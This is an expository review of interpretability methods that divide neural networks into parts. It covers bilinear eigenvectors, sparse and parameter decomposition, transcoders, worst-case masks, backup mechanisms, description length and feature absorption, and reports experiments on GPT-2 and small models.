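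This method's results depend on how large each output is. In the small layer, the coefficients of *x*₁*x*₂ form a row of length 0.71, and those of *x*₁² − *x*₂² form a row of length 1.41. The two rows are at right angles, so the method returns the original outputs and ranks the second one first. If the first output were three times as large, its row would have length 2.12 and it would rank first.

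If the first output were twice as large, the two lengths would be equal. Every mixture of the outputs would then be equally good, and the eigenvectors could point in any direction in the plane, depending on the mixture. The network would still behave the same if the next layer halved its weights on the doubled output. The parts therefore depend on a scale that doesn't affect what the network computes.

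Weighting the outputs removes the tie, but the analyst needs a reason for the weights. Giving all ten digit scores equal weight is reasonable for a digit classifier, though someone worried about confusing 3 with 8 might prefer other weights. In the middle of a language model, an output that later layers don't use should presumably get zero weight, but to determine which outputs they use, the analyst must decide which of those layers' effects matter.

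### Rescaling and rotation

The inputs to a layer have the same problem with units. Suppose an earlier layer doubles *x*₁, and the bilinear layer adjusts its coefficients to compensate. The first output is still *x*₁*x*₂, and in the new coordinates its eigenvectors still point along the diagonals. In terms of the original inputs, though, the parts are different:

*x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

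*x*₁*x*₂ = ⅛(2*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ⅛(2*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

The first line gives the parts before the change and the second gives them after. No experiment on the network's inputs and outputs could favour one over the other.

Ordinary networks allow similar changes. ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, so doubling the weights entering a neuron and halving those leaving it doesn't change the network's output. Rotation works wherever one linear step follows another, but generally not across a ReLU, which treats each coordinate separately. In an attention head without position-dependent rotations, for example, the match between two words is the dot product of a query and a key. Applying the same rotation to both leaves the dot product unchanged but changes the weights in the query and key matrices.

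Rotating the earlier layer's output causes fewer problems for eigenvectors than rescaling it, because the eigenvectors rotate too and each part responds to the same inputs as before. In the digit networks, an analyst could avoid the rescaling problem by combining the first layer with the bilinear one and finding eigenvectors in terms of pixels, which have fixed units. Deeper layers have no such external units. Training may supply a convention for their scale, because a commonly used penalty on large weights favours some scales over others. The most important eigenvectors in separately trained digit networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so the freedom to rescale may matter less in practice than in theory.

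Depth causes a separate problem for bilinear networks. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, the number of eigenvectors in the first layer grows as the network's width raised to the power of its depth. A four-layer network of width 512 would have about 69 billion.

Comparing whole networks is easier than dividing them into parts. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) introduced a similarity score for bilinear and related networks that stays the same when a network is internally rescaled or rotated. The score equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive constant factor. They trained a digit classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The score detected the change, but comparing the networks' outputs on clean images did not. This is a clear advantage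 of working without data, although the score doesn't provide a decomposition of the network.

### Sparse weight decomposition without data

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decomposing ordinary transformers. The method approximates a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a rank-one unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

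Without the zeros, the two matrices would be as arbitrary as any other split into rank-one pieces. Yan and colleagues demonstrated this by setting *B* to a random rotation and calculating the matching *A*. They did this ten times for one matrix of GPT-2 Small, and the model's loss changed by only a few millionths each time. Requiring zeros rules out most of these alternatives, because rotating a sparse matrix usually fills in its zeros.

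The standard version of the method fits *A* and *B* to a small sample of activations by minimising the error in the matrix's output on that sample. An error therefore counts for more if it affects a direction in which activations are often large. The zero-data version uses only the weights and minimises the error in them, which amounts to treating all input directions alike.

Suppose one approximation has an error of 0.3 in the first input direction and 0.1 in the second, while another has errors of 0.1 and 0.4. The squared errors sum to 0.10 and 0.17, so the first approximation is better under the zero-data version. If the average squared activation is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the weighted sums are 9.01 and 1.16, so the second approximation is better under the standard version.

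Yan and colleagues found this trade-off in GPT-2 Small. When *A* and *B* together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the zero-data version's relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version. But the standard version preserved the model's predictions better when few nonzero entries were allowed.

The zero-data units were still useful for explaining particular behaviours. In a less sparse version, three units were enough to keep 96 per cent of the model's score on a task about completing code documentation. A task about choosing a later year took 256 units to keep 99 per cent, and a pronoun task gave the weakest results. The researchers fixed the units before considering any task, as a test of independence of use requires, but they used examples of each task to choose among the units. They also replaced only one matrix, so a high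 score could partly mean that the task needs little from that matrix.

Treating all directions alike is still an assumption about the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that their score, which they call data-free, exactly equals an average over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Real activations are distributed very differently, and "the same spread" depends on the units. If an earlier layer doubled one input and *W* halved the weights that multiply it, the network would behave as before, but the same percentage error in those weights would count a quarter as much.

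### A data statistic in the analysis of attention

Braun and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with their adversarial decomposition. They had used data to find the subcomponents, but wanted to use the weights to work out how the query and key subcomponents interact. If a query subcomponent writes the direction *u* and a key subcomponent writes *u′*, the dot product *u*·*u′* should indicate how strongly the pair affects attention.

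This number isn't well defined, because doubling the direction a subcomponent writes and halving the direction it reads leaves the subcomponent unchanged but doubles *u*·*u′*. The researchers fixed the scale by multiplying each written direction by the length of the direction its subcomponent reads, which requires no data.

The sign is harder to fix. Reversing both of a subcomponent's directions also leaves it unchanged, but turns a dot product of 2 into −2. An analyst could adopt a rule, such as making the first entry positive, but it wouldn't show whether the pair usually increases or decreases attention. That depends on whether activations tend to point along the direction the subcomponent reads or against it. Braun and colleagues therefore write that they "cheat slightly" and take one statistic from the data, the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on the tokens where it matters.

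One sign per subcomponent is very little information, but the analysis that used it made a useful prediction. It picked out a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent in the second layer whose interaction was strongest between nearby words, in several attention heads at once. When the researchers ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent words. An average sign could still mislead if a subcomponent's activation is positive in some kinds of text and negative in others.

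They relied more heavily on data when they compared the directions that different heads read and write. They weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, because they were not interested in similarity along directions where the activations don't vary. By this measure, two heads could look alike on prose and different on computer code, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

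## How the loss decides what counts as the network's function

Every decomposition simplifies the network, so it needs a rule for what the simplified version must get right. An analyst who reads only the weights has to choose which of a layer's outputs to decompose. Researchers who run the network on data make a similar choice through the reconstruction loss, which sets what the parts must reproduce and how heavily each kind of error is weighted. If something in the network doesn't affect the loss, minimizing the loss doesn't favor finding a part for it.

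The broadest loss in common use compares a layer's activations with their reconstruction. A narrower one compares only the outputs of the original and decomposed networks at every token. A loss can also cover a single prediction at one position in one text, which amounts to choosing a task.

### Reproducing activations or outputs

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions. They typically have a size of 10 along the first, but no later layer uses that direction. They have a size of 1 along the second, which determines whether the model predicts "his" or "her". Leaving out the first direction produces a squared error of 100, and leaving out the second produces an error of 1. A small dictionary trained to reproduce the activations will therefore keep the first direction, even though it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

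Researchers can avoid this by training the dictionary end to end. They put the reconstructed activation back into the network, run the remaining layers and compare the final output with the original. Leaving out the first direction then does not increase the loss. Neither loss specifies a behaviour, but under the reconstruction loss the layer's function is to produce a particular activation, while under the end-to-end loss it is only what the layer contributes to predictions.

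Braun and colleagues compared their decomposition of the 67-million-weight model with transcoders for the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's loss on unseen text rose. At first, the loss rose less with parameter decomposition for a given number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting the parts. But the test measured only the model's output, which the parameter decomposition had been trained to reproduce, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce activations.

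Parameter decomposition lost its advantage over transcoders when Braun and colleagues retrained the transcoders end to end. With 16 active latents per layer, the retrained transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 when tested under their training conditions, compared with about 0.42 for parameter decomposition. Much of the original advantage had therefore come from the choice of what each method was trained to reproduce.

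The retrained transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. A researcher who replaces several layers must choose whether to give each replacement clean activations from the original network or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. The researcher can also replace only one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders that each cover a single layer.

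| Conditions in training | Same conditions in the test | Other conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors |
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |

Accurate copies of the MLPs would do about equally well in every test, because they would pass on few errors. The transcoders had instead learned to correct one another. Suppose the first transcoder always writes a value that is 0.1 too low. The second can learn to add 0.1, which makes the final output right. If the second receives input without that error, it still adds 0.1 and makes the output wrong. The output loss rewards this correction even though the original network makes no such correction.

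Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three conditions. Braun and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which masks a different random selection of matrices at each step, so no part can depend on a fixed pattern of errors elsewhere. A second reason is that the masked network is made of pieces of the original weights and keeps the original architecture.

The choice of loss also affected how easy the parts were to interpret. In one test, a language model was given several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the inactive one. Transcoders trained on activations scored about as well as parameter decomposition once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, but end-to-end transcoders scored worse. Training on the output should in theory steer a dictionary towards what the network uses, but it also gives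 the dictionary more freedom to reach the right answer by a different computation.

For parameter decomposition, the two losses conflict less. Braun and colleagues trained one version with an extra term for reproducing activations inside the network. Its error on those activations under random masks was 0.33, compared with 0.41 without the term. They usually leave the term out because perfect reconstruction would include interference between features in superposition, which has no useful effect on the output.

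### How much of the output survives

The aim of preserving the network's output does not specify how closely the masked model must match it. Braun and colleagues measured the masked model's loss on text from outside its training set. All rows except the first leave out the remainder Δ. The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training |
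|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with importance values as strengths | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 6.7 per cent, compared with about 4.9 per cent at a loss of 3.02. The last column looks much worse because a model makes most of its progress early in training, and the small improvements at the end use most of the compute.

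Removing the subcomponents marked as unneeded raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do contribute to the model's predictions. Leaving out the subcomponents with importance values between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, so these add very little.

Braun and colleagues could easily have made the match almost perfect by including a test in training with only the important subcomponents switched on. But the importance network could then have selected made-up pieces for each input, as in the lookup table described earlier. A decomposition with a higher loss can therefore describe the network more accurately than one with a lower loss, so the figures in the table are not enough to establish accuracy.

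Worst-case masks are a stricter test. Braun and colleagues searched for masks that would change the output as much as possible, using the same *r* values for all 128 texts in a batch. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model was therefore much worse than a random guess, even though the search had changed only the remainder and subcomponents that were supposedly wholly or partly unneeded. After 20 steps, the model could still write text that was not complete nonsense.

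These masks have to work on all 128 texts at once, so they are not tailored to a single sentence. But the search adjusts tens of thousands of values, so it may still exploit accidents of that batch. Applying the same masks to new text would help show whether it does. If they did as much damage there, the problem would be in the decomposition, not the batch.

The output loss also gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose a model gives some harmful completion a probability of 0.001, and removing a subcomponent lowers this to 0.0001. The completion is now ten times rarer, but if the other probabilities keep their proportions, the KL divergence is only about 0.0014, compared with the decomposition's average of about 0.24 under random masks. Removing the subcomponent therefore barely raises the loss, even if the text that leads to the completion is common. A safety researcher might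 care about such completions, so a loss that covers every token still suits some questions better than others.

### How much robustness is enough

Braun and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, because an unlimited search could line up the interference from idle mechanisms and reject a good decomposition. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but propose looking at which removals someone might realistically make, and on which inputs. They consider a decomposition robust enough if those removals are unlikely to cause trouble on "any model input we care about".

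Their example is someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only for biology, while leaving its behavior on other subjects unchanged. A set of masks fitted to the accidental interference in one unrelated sentence would probably never arise in such an edit, and if it did, it would disturb the model only on that sentence. A systematic fault is more serious because an ordinary edit could disturb the model on many unrelated texts.

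They also accept that idle mechanisms contribute slightly to the output. A description that omits them is not completely faithful to the network, but it is much shorter and predicts almost everything a user is likely to want.

This answer does bring purposes back, although in a weaker form than a choice of task. A purpose such as editing biology affects whether an existing decomposition is robust enough to use, but it doesn't change how that decomposition divides the network.

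But the standard for a good enough decomposition also affects how researchers make it. They decide how hard to search for bad masks during training, and they adjust the settings until the results seem good enough. With a more demanding standard, they would probably mark more subcomponents as important, and perhaps different ones. The purpose of a decomposition can therefore indirectly influence its parts, before anyone asks about a particular behaviour.

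A more practical problem is that nobody can list every removal in advance. Someone erasing a network's knowledge of biology knows roughly what to remove, but a researcher looking for an unknown dangerous mechanism may try unusual combinations because the usual ones revealed nothing. For that researcher, the divergence of 40.2 is a serious weakness, even if someone making a planned edit would never encounter it.

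### The princess who lost her crown

A researcher who wants to explain one prediction has to select among the parts, even when the parts already exist. Braun and colleagues did this for the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A typical position uses about 205 subcomponents, so the three words up to "lost" would involve around 600, counting a subcomponent once for each position where it appears.

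To shorten the list, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importance values. They replaced the loss that compares all output probabilities with one that depends only on the probability of "her" after "lost". A penalty on importance then removed from the list any subcomponents that this prediction did not depend on.

They made two selections. The first had to work under random and worst-case masks, with a four-step search for the worst case. The second had to work only under plain masks, which set each subcomponent's strength to its importance value, so a subcomponent with a value of zero is absent. The table shows the probability of "her" for each selection under all three kinds of mask.

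| Selection made with | Subcomponents | Plain masks | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and worst-case masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Plain masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents look like an excellent explanation. Four of them together carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", through attention in the fourth layer. The other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. The same six also give "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The lady lost" under plain masks, but only 0.275 under random ones.

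Worst-case masks show that the explanation leaves out much of the computation. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when everything else is absent, but the complete model also contains paths that favour other words, and these have to be suppressed. The larger selection of 150 subcomponents includes more of the parts that suppress them, but it still reaches only 0.443 under worst-case masks, compared with 0.586 for the complete model, so it does not capture everything either.

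Braun and colleagues also selected subcomponents using random masks alone. This selection contained 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

The comparison between 150 and 6 subcomponents exaggerates the effect of the masks, because the penalties also differed. The coefficient on importance was 0.09 for the larger selection and 1.0 for the smaller one. A lower coefficient might have left more than six subcomponents under plain masks. The smaller explanation still fails in the worst case, regardless of why it is small.

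Both selections make the model more confident in "her" than the original model is, because the loss used for selection rewards a high probability for "her" rather than an accurate copy of the original's uncertainty. The original model gives all other words a total probability of 0.414, while the six subcomponents give them only 0.105 under plain masks. This change lowers the selection loss from 0.53 to 0.11, but it counts as an error of at least 0.32 under the loss used to find the subcomponents. The selection loss therefore favors removing parts that shift probability from "her" to other words, while the other loss favors keeping them.

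Ordinary circuit discovery has the same problem. Its usual check is to remove everything outside the circuit, and the six subcomponents pass it. Braun and colleagues think much of the existing work on selecting circuits with masks shares this fault, because few researchers search for the worst combination of removals.

A sentence with a bracket to close gives a clearer example. Removing a group of second-layer attention subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. When the researchers removed the same group from a selection of 158 subcomponents, the probability stayed at about 1.000 under plain masks, which would suggest that the group was irrelevant. Under worst-case masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

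### Fixed parts and changing selections

The princess case suggests a two-stage defence against task relativity. Researchers first find the parts without naming a behaviour, then choose a behaviour and select the parts that matter for it. Only the selection depends on the task, because the parts are like the stations on Cummins's assembly line, which are the same whatever the task.

The procedure fits this description, because the researchers did not change any subcomponent to explain "her". They also selected from the same subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown." This selection had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess selection at the same position in the sentence. The shared subcomponents include the path that responds to the verb. The path that carries femaleness is missing from the prince selection, as it should be.

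The selected parts also pass a removal test. Removing one subcomponent of the fourth layer's attention output, the last step on the path for femaleness, made "his" the model's most likely next word. The explanation needs only 150 of the roughly 600 subcomponents in use.

A harder test of independence of use is whether explanations of separate inputs can be combined. They should combine if the parts that an input doesn't need are harmless to it in any combination. A researcher could then explain how the network handles single sentences, combine those explanations into an account of how it handles pronouns or brackets, and work towards an account of the whole network.

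For the two royal sentences, the combined set has 215 members (150 plus 160, less the 95 they share). It should predict "her" after "princess" and "his" after "prince". The worst-case results give some reason to expect this. The worst combination of extra parts found in four steps of search left "her" at 0.443 and "his" at 0.383, compared with 0.586 and 0.512 in the original model. A combination not chosen to be harmful would probably do less damage.

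The small selections give much weaker grounds for combining explanations. Six subcomponents are also enough for "his" under plain masks, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence with those six, the model predicted "his". Four of them respond in both male and female contexts, which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something overrides it. One small selection contains a path that favours "his", and the other contains a path that favours "her". Each works alone only because the other path is absent, and neither explanation shows which path would determine the prediction if the two selections were combined.

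Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations on a large scale. Combining the explanations of two sentences that differ mainly in one word is an easy case. Combining thousands of explanations means switching on thousands of parts that any one sentence does not need, so small errors have far more chances to add up. The rise in divergence to 40.2 shows that some combinations fail badly, but not whether useful explanations would ever produce them.

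The defence also depends on the first stage being neutral, but its loss favours some questions over others. Suppose a researcher wants a monitor that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when the user seems to be a child. On some texts, the model might compute the user's likely age without this affecting any later word. A loss based on output would then let the method treat the weights involved as unneeded. A dictionary trained on activations might still contain a latent for the user's age, because it has to reproduce the activations whether or not the model uses them.

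Some boundaries may also be in the wrong place for a particular question. For example, one subcomponent in the first layer's MLP, on the path for femaleness, responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, many apparently scientific. Someone explaining how the model handles gender might want to split it. The two-stage defence rules this out, because splitting a part to suit the question would make the parts depend on the task again.

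The defence therefore works reasonably well for questions about what the model is likely to output, where the task mostly determines which existing parts are relevant. The defence is weaker for questions about information inside the network, improbable outputs or unusual interventions, because the first loss did little to make the method find the parts needed to answer them.

### Backup mechanisms

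Most people can live normally with one kidney. Someone who tested organs by removing them, and wanted the shortest list sufficient for health, could list the left kidney and leave out the right. Removing the right kidney would never cause a problem as long as the left one stayed in place, so the list would pass every test even though it describes the body poorly by omitting a working organ.

A loss based on a network's output can produce the same kind of list. The output layer turns scores into probabilities with softmax, whose output hardly changes once one score is far above the rest. Suppose a network chooses among 16 tokens whose scores are all zero, except that two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the correct one. The correct token's probability is almost exactly 1 with both mechanisms, 0.9993 with either one alone, and 0.0625 with neither.

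An explanation passes the removal test if it marks either mechanism alone as needed, and marking one incurs half the importance penalty of marking both. Training therefore favours an explanation that includes only one of the two mechanisms, and no search for worst-case masks will reveal the omission.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network to demonstrate this. It receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers, followed by a linear step that it always needs. During training they switched off each attention layer's contribution 40 per cent of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number without the other.

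They then tested whether the decomposition had missed any backups, meaning parts of the network that compensate when a subcomponent is removed. Removing a subcomponent with a missed backup should do little damage in the complete network, but more in a reduced network made only of the parts that the decomposition found. They flagged a subcomponent if removing it increased the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the complete network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

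In the copying network, many attention subcomponents had a hidden equivalent in the remainder Δ, so the decomposition had missed a large part of one of the network's mechanisms. The test found no sign of this in the 12-layer model's completions "np" and "pd", but it gave preliminary evidence that some backups were missing from the decomposition of CSS code.

The test can miss a lot because it works only when the backup compensates almost completely and the removal has a measurable effect in the reduced network. Few subcomponents meet both conditions. For the "numpy" prompt, removals often did more damage in the complete network than in the reduced one, which makes the two figures hard to compare. The good result for "np" and "pd" therefore does not prove that those circuits are complete.

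Targeted decomposition is especially vulnerable to this problem because it puts everything it does not need into Δ and leaves it unexamined. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that nobody has solved the problem for full decompositions either.

Requiring the parts to reproduce each layer's activations would make backups harder to drop, because leaving out either copying layer would change the activations even when the output stayed the same. This requirement would also bring back the interference that the output loss was meant to exclude. Someone predicting what the network will do in normal use needs only one copy of a mechanism, and including a second just makes the explanation longer. But someone trying to delete a fact from a model needs to find every copy, because the model will still produce the fact if one remains.

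## How sparsity, simplicity and size settings draw the boundaries

For a given dataset and loss, several sets of parts can usually reproduce a network equally well. Decomposition methods choose the simplest of these, so researchers have to decide how to measure simplicity. Most count the parts active on each input and also limit the total number of parts. Neither setting refers to a specific behaviour, but either can change where one part ends and the next begins.

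### Colours and shapes

Suppose a network's inputs are squares and circles, each either red or blue. The network represents each input by adding a direction for its colour to a direction for its shape. The four directions have length one and are at right angles. One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape, so two latents are active on every input. Another has a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favour either.

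A sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations, such as "blue square", over separate latents for colour and shape. L0, the number of active latents, is 1 for the combination and 2 for the separate latents. L1, the sum of their strengths, is 1.41 for a combined direction of length one and 2 for the separate latents. But this network stores colour and shape separately, so the penalty selects the less accurate description. Someone explaining how the network picks out blue objects would have to find both the "blue square" and "blue circle" latents and notice that their directions overlap.

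With more colours and shapes, the size of the dictionary matters too. Leask and colleagues use an example with three of each, which can be represented by six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or by nine, one for each combination. A dictionary limited to six latents can't hold all nine combinations, so it may learn the separate features. If the dictionary has nine latents, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. The larger dictionary divides the same information about the objects differently, without adding any.

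### Measuring simplicity in bits

Counting active latents ignores the cost of a long dictionary. Description length takes it into account by treating an explanation as a message and counting the bits needed to send it. To describe activations this way, someone first sends the dictionary, then states for each input which latents are active and how strongly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper limit on the second part:

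*bits per input* = L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

Here *B* is the number of bits used to encode one strength, and *D* is the number of latents in the dictionary, so identifying one latent takes log₂ *D* bits.

The table applies this formula to the coloured shapes, with seven bits for each strength. Assuming that the network's activations have 768 dimensions and that each number in a dictionary direction also takes seven bits, each extra latent in the dictionary adds 5,376 bits.

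| Colours and shapes | Separate latents | Bits per object | Combined latents | Bits per object | Objects needed to repay the longer dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 18.0 | 4 | 9.0 | None |
| 3 of each | 6 | 19.2 | 9 | 10.2 | 1,792 |
| 100 of each | 200 | 29.3 | 10,000 | 20.3 | About 5.9 million |

With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have four latents, so the combinations always give the shorter description. With three of each, the separate latents give the shorter description for a sample of 1,000 objects, but the combinations do for a sample of 10,000, even though the network and the mixture of objects are the same.

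The result also depends on the code. The formula uses seven bits for every strength, although the strengths in this example never vary. With three colours and three shapes, all equally common, a code that leaves the strengths out needs about 3.2 bits per object for either dictionary. The separate latents then give the shorter total description for a sample of any length, because their dictionary is shorter. Using description length therefore still requires a decision about simplicity, which is made through the choice of code and the length of the message.

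### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing among trained dictionaries by description length. The analyst sets the largest acceptable error, trains dictionaries of various sizes and levels of sparsity, and keeps those within the limit. The analyst then rounds the strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, counts the bits each dictionary needs, and selects the dictionary that needs the fewest.

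A short description can still be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and explain a group of latents by adding up their explanations. Their practical reason is that there are far too many possible groups for anyone to study them all.

They tried the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Wide ones with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these two extremes, and it learned longer strokes that several digits could share.

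Strokes are a sensible way to divide digits, and nobody designed the method to look for them. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found less encouraging results in a language model, where total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents were. The shortest description may be a good default but not the best choice for every question. A researcher checking whether a network had memorised particular images, for example, might prefer the latents that resemble whole digits.

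Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared three descriptions of one layer of GPT-2. A published dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, though it explains only 93 per cent of the variance. Sending all 768 activation values takes 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary has a separate latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the bits that identify the latent by the bits for its strength, instead of adding the two. With either figure, the published dictionary gives the shortest description.

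A dictionary doesn't need a latent for every possible passage, however. One with a latent for each token in a sample of 300 million tokens needs only about 35 bits per token, far fewer than 1,405. Such a lookup table would be the best explanation of the sample if these bits were the only criterion.

The lookup table comes out worse only when the analyst counts the bits needed for the dictionary. Each of the table's latents takes 5,376 bits and is used for a single token, whereas the 25,000-latent dictionary takes less than half a bit per token when its total is spread over the sample. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary's bits as a fixed amount that matters little when there is enough data. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but a lookup table grows with the sample. Measuring the error on unseen text would also rule out the table, because it has no latents for new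 passages.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. The split could reflect distinctions the network makes, or it could merely allow the dictionary to describe the activations more compactly.

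Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Splitting lowers the average number of active latents if the features ever occur together. It does not always lower the number of bits in a code that records only which latents are active, as the table shows for features that are each present on 10 per cent of inputs.

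| | A and B are independent | A and B occur together on 8 per cent of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average active, two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active, three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits per input, two latents | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits per input, three latents | 0.954 | 0.685 |

Minimising description length would keep A and B separate when they are independent and give the pair its own latent when they usually occur together. This improves on always splitting, but the result still depends on how often the features coincide in the data. Even if a network handled A and B with entirely separate weights in both cases, the dictionary would divide them differently.

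### Absorption and the wrong L0

Sparsity can also leave gaps in what appears to be a general latent. Suppose half the inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. Ideally, an "animal" latent would be active for every animal and a second latent for every bird. An ordinary dictionary can reduce L0 from 0.75 to 0.5 by using one latent for birds and another for all other animals. The bird latent's direction then has to include the general animal direction.

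Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this kind of failure feature absorption. They studied latents that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but stayed inactive on some of them. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. Absorption is a danger for anyone who uses a latent as a monitor. A monitor for animals built on the general latent would miss every bird, even though every example that activated it would look correct.

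Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code would favour the more natural division. The sender first states whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. In the example, this takes 1.5 bits per input, while coding the two exclusive latents separately takes about 1.62, even though the hierarchical code has a higher L0. The analyst has to design the dictionary to allow such hierarchies, which is another assumption about how the features are organised.

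Setting L0 wrongly can corrupt latents even without a hierarchy. Suppose a dictionary can use only one latent at a time, and a feature with direction (1, 0) occurs alone half the time and with a second feature, with direction (0, 1), the other half. A latent along (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it about 32 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.19. The tilted latent reconstructs the inputs better but doesn't match the direction of either feature.

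Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report this kind of mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*. When L0 is too low, dictionaries mix correlated features because doing so improves reconstruction. When it is too high, training can lead to other solutions that also mix features. This suggests that L0 does more than set the level of detail, and that some values would be wrong for any question because the resulting latents don't correspond to features the network represents.

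If there is a correct L0, researchers might find it from the network and the data instead of choosing it to suit a task, which would partly support independence of result. But a correct average L0 would not prevent absorption or determine how large the dictionary should be.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They used eight dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each on 300 million tokens, and two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The table gives four of the GPT-2 results.

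| Latents in dictionary | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better while using about the same number of active latents. To find out why, Leask and colleagues developed a technique called stitching, in which they insert latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent probably repeats information the smaller dictionary already has, and the researchers have to remove the matching latents from the smaller dictionary.

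Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were new compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 at other times. The larger dictionary's error rose by half as much.

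These new latents show that the small dictionaries are incomplete. Other latents in the larger dictionaries covered information that the smaller ones already captured. Some of these resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, and could represent combinations like "blue square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It used about four latents for each direction. For example, it rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

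A language model could often identify the original latent from descriptions of its pieces. It chose the correct latent from five candidates in 73 per cent of 1,000 trials, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The pieces also resembled latents from a dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

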